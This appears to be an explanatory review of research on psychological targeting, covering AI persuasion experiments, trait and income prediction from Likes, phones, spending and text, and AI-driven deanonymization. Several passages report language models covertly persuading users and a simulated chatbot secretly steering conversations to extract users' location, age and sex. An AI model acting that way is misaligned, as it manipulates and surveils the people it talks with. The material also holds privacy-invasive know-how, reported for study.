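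### Personality or circumstances

Many experiments described as tests of personalisation do not use personality. They give a language model facts such as a person's age, job or political party, and let it choose arguments to fit. A pensions advertisement might be tailored to personality alone, by sounding reassuring to an anxious reader, or to facts alone, by telling a 58-year-old nurse when nurses can retire.

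In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either another person or the language model GPT-4. When the model had a few demographic facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its side afterward were about 80% higher than in a debate with a person. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites one study in which targeting by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than giving everyone the single best message. The beauty campaign made no such comparison. *Tailored Truths* also cites Hackenburg and Margetts, who found that messages written by GPT-4 were equally persuasive with and without targeting.

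The largest test so far found a real but very small gain from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had been trained on further details such as age and party. Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

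A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and personalisation added about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points, and each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Knowing a great deal about someone therefore added about as much as one or two more claims. The models told to use facts also made more false claims. The personal details included no personality scores, so the experiment didn't test whether matching to personality would have worked better.

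Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated the two kinds of tailoring in one experiment. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with the model GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that could reasonably be ranked in any order, and assigned the model a ranking to defend regardless of what the person thought. For half of the participants, the model adapted its manner to their scores on a 20-statement Big Five test. With a very extraverted person, for example, it used exclamation marks and emojis. For half of the participants, chosen independently of the first half, it tied each argument to their values and to facts about their life, such as their job, income and age.

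Matching the model's manner to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings. Tailoring the arguments did have an effect, with 59% of people changing their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and they tended to move towards the model's choice. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the advice as more correct or the model as more trustworthy.

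This is the most direct evidence that circumstances matter more than personality, but it has limits. With 120 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of personality that changed the minds of several people in a hundred. It also matched only the model's manner to personality, whereas the 2017 advertisements changed the pictures and the appeal as well. The tailoring that worked also drew on people's values, which are part of their psychology, and not just on plain facts.

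Mentioning someone's circumstances doesn't always help either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) gave 407 people a fictional task about which they had no prior knowledge or opinions. Tailoring to context or using a warm tone made the assistant less persuasive, but doing both made it more persuasive. Personal details may seem irrelevant or intrusive when people have no stake in the task, though the study doesn't establish why tailoring alone reduced persuasion.

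Effects measured after one conversation may also be a poor guide to the effects of months of use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some models had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey that included psychological scales, some had access to earlier conversations, and some had no personal information. People came to see the model as closer and more competent mostly through repeated use, whether or not it had information about them. But personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice.

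A longer field experiment tested covert persuasion without matching it to personality. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant argued against a universal basic income to supporters and for it to opponents when their conversations allowed it. After eight weeks, it had barely changed their views.

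## Later tests: Likes again, phones, purchases and the pooled evidence

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel expected their 2013 result to hold for other records too, such as search queries, browsing histories and purchases. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal*, found 327 studies that estimated facts such as age, gender, religion or income from online traces, which ranged from tweets and emails to Wi-Fi traffic and the game World of Warcraft. Most of these studies estimated gender, which is easier to predict than income or personality.

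### Income from Likes and posts

People rarely say what they earn, and on dating sites fewer than one user in ten does. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, tried to estimate income from Facebook data. In early 2015 Qualtrics, which had recruited participants for Kogan's app the previous summer, surveyed 7,180 American users, who reported their 2014 income and were asked to share their Likes and posts. The researchers dropped 2,461 people who failed an attention check, 516 whose Facebook ID appeared more than once, and 1,580 with fewer than 10 Likes or 500 words of posts, which left 2,623.

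The researchers followed the method of the earlier studies. They used singular value decomposition to compress each person's Likes to 300 numbers and the words and phrases in their posts to 700. They then predicted the logarithm of income with a regression that penalized large weights, and measured its accuracy by 10-fold cross-validation. They also tested predictions from ordinary background facts, alone and combined with the Facebook data. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported income.

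| Background facts in the model | No Facebook data | With Likes | With posts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All of these, plus industry and zip code | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Likes predicted income better than age, gender and ethnicity did, but slightly worse than education alone. They added nothing to a model that already included all the background facts. Sinan Aral had asked in 2013 whether a few demographic details might predict as well as Likes, and for income they did. Posts, however, raised the share of variance explained from 18% to 23% even with every background fact in the model.

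Likes might have predicted better with components derived from more recent data. The researchers took theirs from the much larger myPersonality data set, which ends in 2012, so pages that became popular later presumably had little effect on the predictions. This was probably less of a problem for words, since everyday vocabulary changes more slowly than the pages people like.

With a correlation of 0.43, the model's typical error is about 10% smaller than if it guessed the same income for everyone. Matz and colleagues considered this accurate enough for choosing who sees an advertisement but not for negotiating a salary. A small employer would have little reason to build such a model, since it can ask candidates what they expect to earn.

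### Thirty days of phone logs

Phones record much more of a person's day than Facebook does. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, analysed 30 days of logs from 624 volunteers, most of them young and well educated. The researchers' own Android app logged 25 million events, such as calls, app launches, songs, locations and battery charging, but no names or message content. Each volunteer also answered a 300-statement personality questionnaire. Such studies are rarer than those on social media, according to *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (2023), possibly because recording the data takes work.

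The models used 1,821 variables, almost three for every volunteer, so they could easily have fitted noise. Machine-learning methods also have settings, such as how many variables to consider at each step, and a researcher who tries several settings and reports the best result on the test group will make the model look better than it is. Stachl and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation. They split the training group again to choose the settings and used the test group only to measure accuracy. The 2013 team had not taken this precaution when it chose its 100 components. The omission did little harm with 54,373 personality scores, but it could have done a lot with only 624 volunteers.

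The best models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Their predictions correlated with personality scores at 0.37 for extraversion, 0.31 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for openness. For agreeableness the correlation was 0.05, and the predictions were no better than giving everyone the average score. The models could not predict overall emotional stability either, though they could predict two of its narrower components.

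Many of the predictors make sense. Extraverts made more calls, especially at night. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day, and those who loved order tended to unplug the phone when the battery was above 60%. Open people took more photos and spent less time in sports news apps.

The paper's abstract gives median correlations of 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for narrow ones, but these are medians over repeated tests of the single best trait, extraversion, and the single best component, sociableness, rather than typical results. Stachl and colleagues also describe their accuracy as similar to that of predictions from social media, but they base this only on the models that beat guessing, 20 of the 35 they tried. Phone data predicted extraversion and conscientiousness about as well as Likes had, but did far worse for agreeableness, which Likes had predicted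 with a correlation of 0.30.

The researchers expect that longer records, more sensors and the content of messages would improve accuracy. This is plausible but untested, and they also think earlier phone studies probably overestimated their own accuracy, so the forecast deserves some caution.

### Bank records and musical taste

Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending*, obtained two million transactions, covering a year, for 2,193 users of a British money-management app. They converted spending into shares of each person's total, so that someone who spends £500 out of £30,000 on books counts the same as someone who spends £50 out of £3,000. They trained random forests on 279 categories of spending and on groups of shops that the same customers tend to use, such as coffee chains.

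The average correlation for the Big Five was only 0.15. It was higher for two narrower traits, at 0.33 for materialism and a little lower for self-control. The materialism questionnaire asks people whether they like a lot of luxury in their life and whether they would be happier if they could afford more things, so it already asks about spending. The openness statements in the 2013 study overlapped with Likes in a similar way.

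A model using only age and gender averaged 0.11 across all seven traits, compared with 0.19 for spending and 0.20 for all the predictors combined. Age and gender predicted agreeableness better than spending did, even though the researchers could work out the gender of only about half the participants.

Gladstone and colleagues had thought spending might predict personality either better or worse than Likes. Spending is mostly hidden from other people, so it might reflect character more honestly. But people Like things partly to show others who they are, and a personality questionnaire also records how people see themselves. The results fit the idea that public statements predict better, which agrees with Sherman's remark that a Like is a kind of self-description. Spending is also an imprecise record of one person's tastes, since much of it goes on bills, groceries and family. The comparison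 is loose, because the studies used different people and questionnaires. The spending study's test had only two statements per trait, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation from 0.15 to 0.21.

Musical preferences predicted personality slightly better. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists the results of Nave and colleagues, who used the musical preferences of 21,929 Facebook users. The correlations range from 0.17 for agreeableness to 0.30 for openness and average 0.21.

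### Ten years of Likes, one topic at a time

Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, tested Likes again with 601 Italian Facebook users who had at least ten years of Likes and had taken a 10-statement personality test in 2018. The participants had Liked 434,252 different pages, so the researchers replaced each page with the category Facebook had assigned to it. They then used topic modelling, which finds categories that tend to occur together, to form 20 topics such as nightclubs or video games. For each of the ten years, they counted each person's Likes in each topic and correlated the counts with the traits. They then averaged the correlations across the ten years.

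The strongest average correlations were between 0.10 and 0.15 in size. Open people tended to have more Likes for arts and culture (0.11) and extraverts more for nightclubs (0.12), while conscientious people tended to have fewer for musicians (−0.15) and games (−0.14). Agreeableness and emotional stability had correlations below 0.10 in size with every topic. Controlling for gender, age and education changed little. The correlations were mostly stable over the decade, so even Likes from nine years earlier were weakly related to personality, though openness correlated more strongly with recent Likes.

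Conscientiousness had significant negative correlations with 16 of the 20 topics. Most of these correlations may reflect that conscientious people Liked fewer pages overall (−0.15), since anyone who Likes fewer pages will have a lower count in nearly every topic.

These figures look much weaker than the 0.43 for openness in the 2013 study, but they measure something else. The 2013 figure shows how well a model did after combining everything it had about a person, whereas each Italian figure concerns one topic and one year's Likes at a time. Many weak clues can add up to a strong prediction if they are different clues. Suppose that *k* topics each correlate at *r* with a trait and at *c* with one another. The best weighted combination then explains this share of the variance:

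R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If 20 topics each correlate at 0.10 with the trait and are uncorrelated with each other, R² is 20 × 0.01, or 0.20, and the combination correlates with the trait at 0.45. If every pair of topics correlates at 0.5, perhaps because some people Like more of everything, R² falls to 0.019 and the correlation to 0.14. The same small correlations could therefore produce a good model or a nearly useless one. Marengo and Settanni did not train a model, so their study doesn't show whether Likes predict personality less well than they did in 2013, but it does show that the links are real and lasting in a country other than the United States.

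### Seventeen studies from one app

According to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), researchers have published hundreds of studies that infer psychological characteristics from digital records, but their progress is still difficult to summarise. One obstacle is that the studies report different quantities, as described above. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) pooled earlier results in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* and got correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag pointed out that some of those studies, such as Quercia and colleagues' work on extraversion and the number of friends, had only correlated a single indicator with a trait. The pooled figures therefore don't strictly measure the accuracy of trained models.

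Marengo and Montag included only trained models that used Facebook data. Across 23 studies in 21 papers, the average correlation was 0.34 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.43). Extraversion was again the easiest trait to predict (0.39) and agreeableness the hardest (0.28).

However, 17 of the 23 studies used data from myPersonality. Two more shared the 167 profiles that Golbeck and colleagues had collected, or a related sample, and only four used their own data, from 62 to 565 users each. A standard meta-analysis assumes that the studies are independent, so that their random errors cancel out. Studies of the same volunteers can repeat the same errors, for instance if people who enjoy personality quizzes are unusually easy to predict.

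Azucar and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out eight eligible papers. Marengo and Montag kept them and used a multilevel model, which treats each result as the overall average plus separate deviations for the data source, the study and the individual result. They estimated that 89% of the variation lay between studies and almost none between data sources. This is weak evidence that the data source made little difference, because there were only six sources and one supplied 17 of the studies. These papers don't show how well the results hold for people who never used the app.

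This count understates the reliance on myPersonality. The income study built its components from myPersonality data, which was also used to choose the audiences for the 2017 advertisements. Research on gender has a similar problem. Hinds and Joinson found that 105 of the 241 papers on gender came from a single series of workshops, where the organisers supplied the data and teams competed to analyse it.

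One advantage of a shared data set is that differences between teams' results come largely from their methods. Averaged over the five traits, the correlations in the myPersonality papers range from 0.17 to 0.66. The highest comes from Markovikj and colleagues, who had 250 users and measured accuracy on the same people they had used to train the model. The 2013 study, which had 54,373 people and tested its predictions on people left out of the training, averaged 0.34.

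### Why the newest estimate is lower

Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. They found that digital footprints predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, or a correlation of about 0.22. The table converts this and the other results to a common measure. As before, the last column shows how often a prediction would put someone in the correct half of the scale if the scores follow bell curves.

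| Result | Correlation | Variance explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, Big Five average (2013) | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |
| Likes, income | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Likes and posts, income | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Phone logs, extraversion | 0.37 | 14% | 62% |
| Phone logs, agreeableness | 0.05 | under 1% | 52% |
| Musical taste, Big Five average | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Spending, Big Five average | 0.15 | 2% | 55% |
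| Spending, materialism | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Pooled: Azucar and colleagues, by trait | 0.29 to 0.40 | 8% to 16% | 59% to 63% |
| Pooled: Marengo and Montag | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |
| Pooled: *Digital data and personality* | 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| Pooled: Perla and colleagues | about 0.22 | about 5% | 57% |

Perla and colleagues describe methodological problems throughout the field and conclude that a study's rigour affects its reported accuracy more than the type of model or data does. The spread among the myPersonality papers fits that. Marengo and Montag found no significant difference in accuracy between studies that tested their models on new people and studies that didn't, but the interval for that difference, −0.16 to 0.24, is wide enough to include a large inflation in the studies that didn't.

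Their average may also be too high because they took the best model for each trait from every study. Suppose a team tries ten models, each of which would really reach 0.30, and tests them on 400 people. Chance would spread the results by about 0.05 on either side. If the ten errors were unrelated, the best result would average 0.37. Models tested on the same people tend to have similar errors, so the actual bias is smaller, and it almost disappears with tens of thousands of users.

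Large studies are also the best reason to doubt that 0.22 is the limit. In Marengo and Montag's data, the more precise studies reported higher accuracy, because a model learns more from more people. If journals were rejecting small studies with weak results, the less precise studies would be expected to report higher accuracy instead. Four of the Facebook studies had over 50,000 users, tested their models on people outside the training group and reported each trait separately. Their averages all lie between 0.30 and 0.35. All four used myPersonality data, so we can't tell from them whether the results would be the same for other people, but a company with that many questionnaires and its own users' Likes could probably do better than the average study.

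Converting 5% to 0.22 treats variance explained as the square of the correlation, but some researchers calculate it from the size of the prediction errors. The two measures agree only if the predictions have the right spread. Stretching the predictions, as Samson described, can even make the error-based figure negative. Some of the gap between 12% and 5% could therefore come from the choice of measure.

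Predicting personality accurately is useful to an advertiser only if messages matched to personality change behaviour. Perla and colleagues also pooled tests of such messages and found negligible effects on behaviour. When they allowed for flaws in design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from digital footprint to changed behaviour, approached zero. This is unsurprising, because the two weak correlations multiply. If people's real extraversion correlated at 0.10 with their response to a message, a predicted score with an accuracy of 0.22 would correlate with the response at only about 0.022. The other pooled estimate of accuracy, 0.34, would give 0.034, so it hardly matters here which estimate is right.

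*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, a meta-analysis of more than 700 studies, reports more favourable results for matching in general. Matched messages were more persuasive on average, but the benefit was uneven and smaller when researchers matched messages to differences between individuals, as psychological targeting does. The outcomes also included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to measure than purchases or votes.

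In the 2017 beauty campaign, matched advertisements produced 54% more purchases than mismatched ones, yet the correlation between seeing a matched advertisement and buying something was only about 0.002, because almost nobody bought anything. If the matching caused the difference, it could still be profitable for a retailer that reaches millions of people cheaply.

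## Language models that infer traits from text

Every method described so far began with people who had taken a test. The 2013 models could score someone new only after the researchers had fitted them to thousands of volunteers, and only from pages that enough of the volunteers had Liked. A large language model, software trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, can score someone without this preparation. Anyone can paste in a person's posts and get a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait.

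Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because the request contains no scored examples. The model's associations between words and traits come from its training text. Since nobody has fitted its scores to real test results, it can rank people in roughly the right order and still score all of them too high. A regression largely avoids that error because fitting it matches the average prediction to the average score.

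Two other methods still need writing and test scores from volunteers. In the first, researchers use a language model to turn each volunteer's writing into an embedding, a list of often 768 to 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then fit a regression that predicts test scores from those numbers, as the 2013 study did with 100 components computed from Likes. In the second, called fine-tuning, they continue training the language model itself on pairs of texts and scores.

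### Private facts from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer facts about people rather than their personality. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments, and recording whatever they could work out about eight attributes. They gave the comments to nine models and scored them only on the facts of which the researchers had been at least "quite certain". GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of these facts with its first guess.

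| Attribute | Profiles with a confident label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 98% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 93% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 92% |
| Location | 232 | 86% |
| Age | 120 | 78% |
| Occupation | 74 | 72% |
| Education | 115 | 68% |
| Income | 40 | 63% |

The researchers never asked the Reddit users whether the labels were right, so the percentages measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers. The readers had an advantage, since they could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. But if a user had misled them and GPT-4 in the same way, the wrong guess would count as correct.

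The readers were confident about only 1,066 of the 4,160 facts they looked for (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or 26%, even though the comments came only from forums likely to contain personal details. GPT-4 was very good at finding what an attentive stranger could find, but the study doesn't show what it can infer about people who reveal little about themselves. The 2013 study had the same limitation for politics and religion.

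The language models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took 1/240 of the time. One prompt covered all eight attributes, whereas a model based on Likes needs new training data for each trait, from people whose trait is already known.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly steered the conversation to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 invented users. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated ones.

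### Personality from status updates

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) tried zero-shot prompting on the myPersonality data. They chose 1,000 people who had completed the app's 100-statement questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. They gave each person's 200 most recent updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20 and asked for trait ratings from 1 to 5. They repeated each request three times and averaged the results.

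GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's own scores at 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. The 2013 models, which were built from tens of thousands of test scores, averaged 0.34. GPT-4 came close without any such scores, but it used posts instead of Likes, so the comparison doesn't show which method would predict better from the same data.

Much of the accuracy came from the first 20 updates, which together average about 340 words. More updates improved accuracy for most traits, but the gains soon shrank, as they had with Likes.

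### Agreement between models

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) examines whether a high correlation between two models' personality ratings is evidence that both are right. The sample was 1,214 Italian Facebook users, mostly young women, who had taken a 10-statement personality test in 2018. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each person's posts from the previous two years, ten times for each year, and averaged the ratings.

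Correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. The average of the two models' ratings correlated with people's own scores at only 0.13 to 0.23, or 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for the short test's unreliability.

If the two models' ratings were related only through the real trait, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the trait. For extraversion, the corrected correlations are 0.25 and 0.26, which gives about 0.07. The actual correlation was 0.83, so nearly all of the agreement must come from something other than self-reported extraversion.

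The models may share stereotypes. Both learned from large collections of human writing, and both would probably give a high extraversion score to someone who posts about parties, however that person answers a questionnaire. Marengo and colleagues take a more favourable view, that the two models pick up similar signals relevant to personality. The posts might, for example, show how a person comes across to others, which a questionnaire can miss. If so, the models' ratings should match friends' ratings better than people's own scores. Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for 68 of their users, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with them at 0.28, slightly below the 0.31 for people's own scores in the full sample. That doesn't support the favourable view, but 68 people are too few to rule it out.

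Peters and Matz's data clearly show one stereotype in GPT-4's ratings. Women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness in the questionnaires, where the reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, but the gap in GPT-4's ratings was about 0.9. Women also scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism in the questionnaires, while GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. The bias affected the level of the scores more than how people ranked, since the correlations within each gender were about the same as those for both genders together. Marengo and colleagues removed the effects of sex and age from their correlations, so a stereotype about women can't explain why their two models agreed.

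Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used a stricter test on the myPersonality data. They gave GPT-4 and three open models a user's posts and asked them to answer a 60-question personality test as that user would. They compared the results with answers the models gave without posts, and with answers drawn at random from the scores typical of the population. Giving the models posts did not consistently reduce the error, and neither did giving them more posts. The models were most accurate for people near the average, and often gave middling scores to people at the extremes.

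This is compatible with Peters and Matz's correlation of 0.31, because adding the same error to everyone's prediction doesn't change a correlation. Even well-fitted predictions with that correlation have a typical error only 5% smaller than the error from giving everyone the average score. If all the predictions were too high by about a third of a standard deviation, this advantage would disappear.

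Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a user's real Big Five scores without any posts. GPT-4's questionnaire answers were then fairly consistent with the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. The difficulty was therefore more in inferring traits from posts than in answering the questionnaire to match known traits.

### Interviews

People reveal more in an interview than in a status update, and researchers have recently reported much higher correlations from transcripts. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 518 adults who had described the previous day and then some stressful or happy experiences. The transcripts averaged 2,955 words, and each person had taken a 10-statement personality test.

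Zero-shot prompting with GPT-5 mini almost completely failed. Its best correlation was 0.16, for conscientiousness, and its average was about 0.01. The researchers trained the other methods on 414 people and tested them on the remaining 104. A regression on the best embeddings reached 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini twice gave 0.69 and 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 both times for agreeableness, but the correlations for openness were slightly negative.

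The high figures may not reflect personality alone. The 518 people came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the questions differed between studies. A transcript about fighting fires shows which group the speaker belongs to. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model can score well by recognising the group.

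One of the team's checks fits this explanation. With one of the smaller embedding models, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 after training on 82 people and 0.48 after training on all 414. Learning to tell five groups apart should take fewer examples than learning subtle signs of character. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that they should have adjusted the regression's settings for each sample size, which may also be true. Testing the models within a single group would help to settle the question.

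Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, largely avoided this problem. They used life-story interviews with about 1,400 people aged 55 to 64 from the St Louis area, who had answered a 240-statement questionnaire. Their language model could process only a few hundred words at once, so they cut each transcript into overlapping pieces, fine-tuned the model on the pieces, and trained a second, smaller network to combine the results in order. The combined system explained between 30% of the variance (for openness and conscientiousness) and 52% (for neuroticism), equivalent to correlations of about 0.55 to 0.72.

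These would be the best results in the field, but some of the figures are odd. The same language model without the second network explained only 12% of the variance in extraversion, and adding the network raised this to 50%. For a weaker version of the system, the researchers report an average squared error of 1.9 on standardised scores, where predicting the average score for everyone would give about 1. An error that large implies a strongly negative share of variance explained, but they report 1%. Another team should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

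Embeddings have also done well on Reddit posts. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that a network trained on embeddings beat zero-shot GPT-4o by 45% on average. They had 935,102 posts by only 1,568 people and treated each post as a separate case. If they also split the posts at random, as their description suggests, nearly everyone had posts in both the training and test data. The network could then have learned to recognise a writer's favourite topics and repeat that writer's score. The prompt for GPT-4o also wrongly described the posts as answers to five questions.

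Zero-shot prompting can work when people talk about something closer to what researchers want to measure. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models' ratings of a few minutes of recorded speech correlated at 0.42 on average with people's own reports of psychiatric symptoms, which is about how well such reports agree with the judgments of friends, family and clinicians. People may mention low mood or worry directly when they describe their day, but they are less likely to mention how organised they are.

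### Accuracy compared with 2013

The table gives the correlation with people's own scores, averaged across the five traits. The figure for life stories is the square root of the variance explained.

| Study | People tested | Evidence | Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) | 54,373 | Likes | Regression | 0.34 |
| Peters and Matz | 1,000 | 200 status updates | GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.31 |
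| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook posts | Two models, zero-shot | 0.17 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 518 | Interviews | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 104 | Interviews | Embeddings and regression | 0.33 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 104 | Interviews | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Hussain and colleagues | about 1,400 | Life stories | Fine-tuned model and second network | about 0.64 |

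Zero-shot prompting has not predicted traits more accurately than the 2013 study did. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini, which is small, might do better, but moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average only from 0.27 to 0.31. Fine-tuning on interviews may have improved accuracy, if Hussain and colleagues' result holds up. But people in an interview are telling a researcher about their lives, whereas they leave digital footprints without meaning to describe themselves.

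### Test data in the training text

A language model may have seen the test material during training. Researchers in this field have shared the same few labelled collections for years. The first of these was a set of essays from 1999, according to *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025). Hundreds of people had access to the myPersonality data, not counting anyone who found the exposed login, so copies could have reached a training set.

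Seeing the posts during training would not help a model much unless it had also seen the scores and could match the two. Staab and colleagues looked for memorised text in their Reddit comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. They had also written the labels and kept them private, so no model could have memorised them.

The private data sets gave weaker zero-shot results than myPersonality did, as one would expect if GPT-4 had memorised some of the myPersonality scores. But the two Facebook studies also differ in simpler ways. Correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires changes the result from 0.31 to about 0.32 for myPersonality and from 0.17 to about 0.25 for the Italian users, which narrows the gap. The Italian users also had about 94 posts on average, compared with 200 for the myPersonality users. These differences could account for the gap, but only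 a test on new people with plenty of posts and a long questionnaire would show whether memorisation plays any part.

### Chatbot histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of all the messages they collected, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits.

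The researchers used an open model, Llama 3.3, to remove every message in which someone stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They asked the same model to infer age, gender and country from the rest. It got gender right for about 76% of people, compared with 66% for always guessing "male". Its F1 score for country was 0.86, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common one. The country result is less surprising than it looks, because the filter did not target statements about location and it is easy to guess the country of a Brazilian who writes in Portuguese.

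The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, and its explanations often cited technical subjects such as Linux, software or finance. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. A model's written explanation isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer, but here the explanations are consistent with the errors. Most of the people in this sample who asked about Linux may well have been men, so a stereotype can raise average accuracy while making the guess wrong for every woman who asked about it.

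Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT conversations gave the best F1 scores for age (0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were best for gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). Because 174 of the 212 were men, always guessing "male" would score 0.74 for gender.

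The company that runs a chatbot already has these histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes how ChatGPT also selects details about a user that could be useful in later conversations and saves them as "memories". These memories form part of a profile before anyone asks for one.

### From traits to names

Inferred facts become more dangerous when someone can attach them to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers had AI agents search the web for people's identities using descriptions drawn from their posts. So that they could check the agents' answers, the researchers chose people who posted under their real identities, then used a language model to remove names, handles and other unique identifiers. People who choose a pseudonym may be more careful about what they reveal, so they may be harder to find than the people in this test.

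Each search cost between $1 and $4. Kogan's survey had cost SCL less than three cents per voter, so the old method would still be cheaper for scoring a whole electorate. For a stalker, a suspicious employer or anyone else who wants to know about one particular person, an agent is far cheaper because it needs no survey, app or volunteers.

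## Blocking the inference: cloaking tools, platform changes and the law

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel ended their 2013 paper by hoping that companies would give users "transparency and control" over their information. Without transparency, users can do little with that control, because Likes that reveal private traits can look as harmless as one for Britney Spears.

### Hiding the Likes that count most

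Chen and colleagues proposed a "cloaking device" in a 2015 working paper and again in a 2017 journal article. It would let a user hide a chosen Like from the company's model, which would then make its predictions as if the user had never clicked it. Friends would still see the Like. The company would also tell the user which Likes to hide.

The method assumes that a company targets the tenth of users with the highest scores for a trait, so the cut-off is the score that separates them from everyone else. A user's score is the sum of the weights of the pages they have Liked. The method hides the Like with the largest weight, then the next largest, and so on until the score falls below the cut-off.

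Suppose the cut-off is 1.0 and a user has Liked five pages with weights of 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 2.6. Hiding the first page lowers the score to 1.5, and hiding the second lowers it to 0.7, which is below the cut-off, so this user needs to hide two Likes. Because the weights add up, hiding the largest first always leaves the user with the fewest Likes to hide.

Chen and colleagues tried this on myPersonality data from 164,883 Americans, using models built the same way as those in the 2013 study. The table shows the average number of Likes a targeted user had to hide, according to the 2016 version of their paper. The last column is for naive Bayes, a different kind of model.

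| Trait | All targeted users | Those who have the trait | Those who don't | All, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| IQ of 130 or more | 6.6 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
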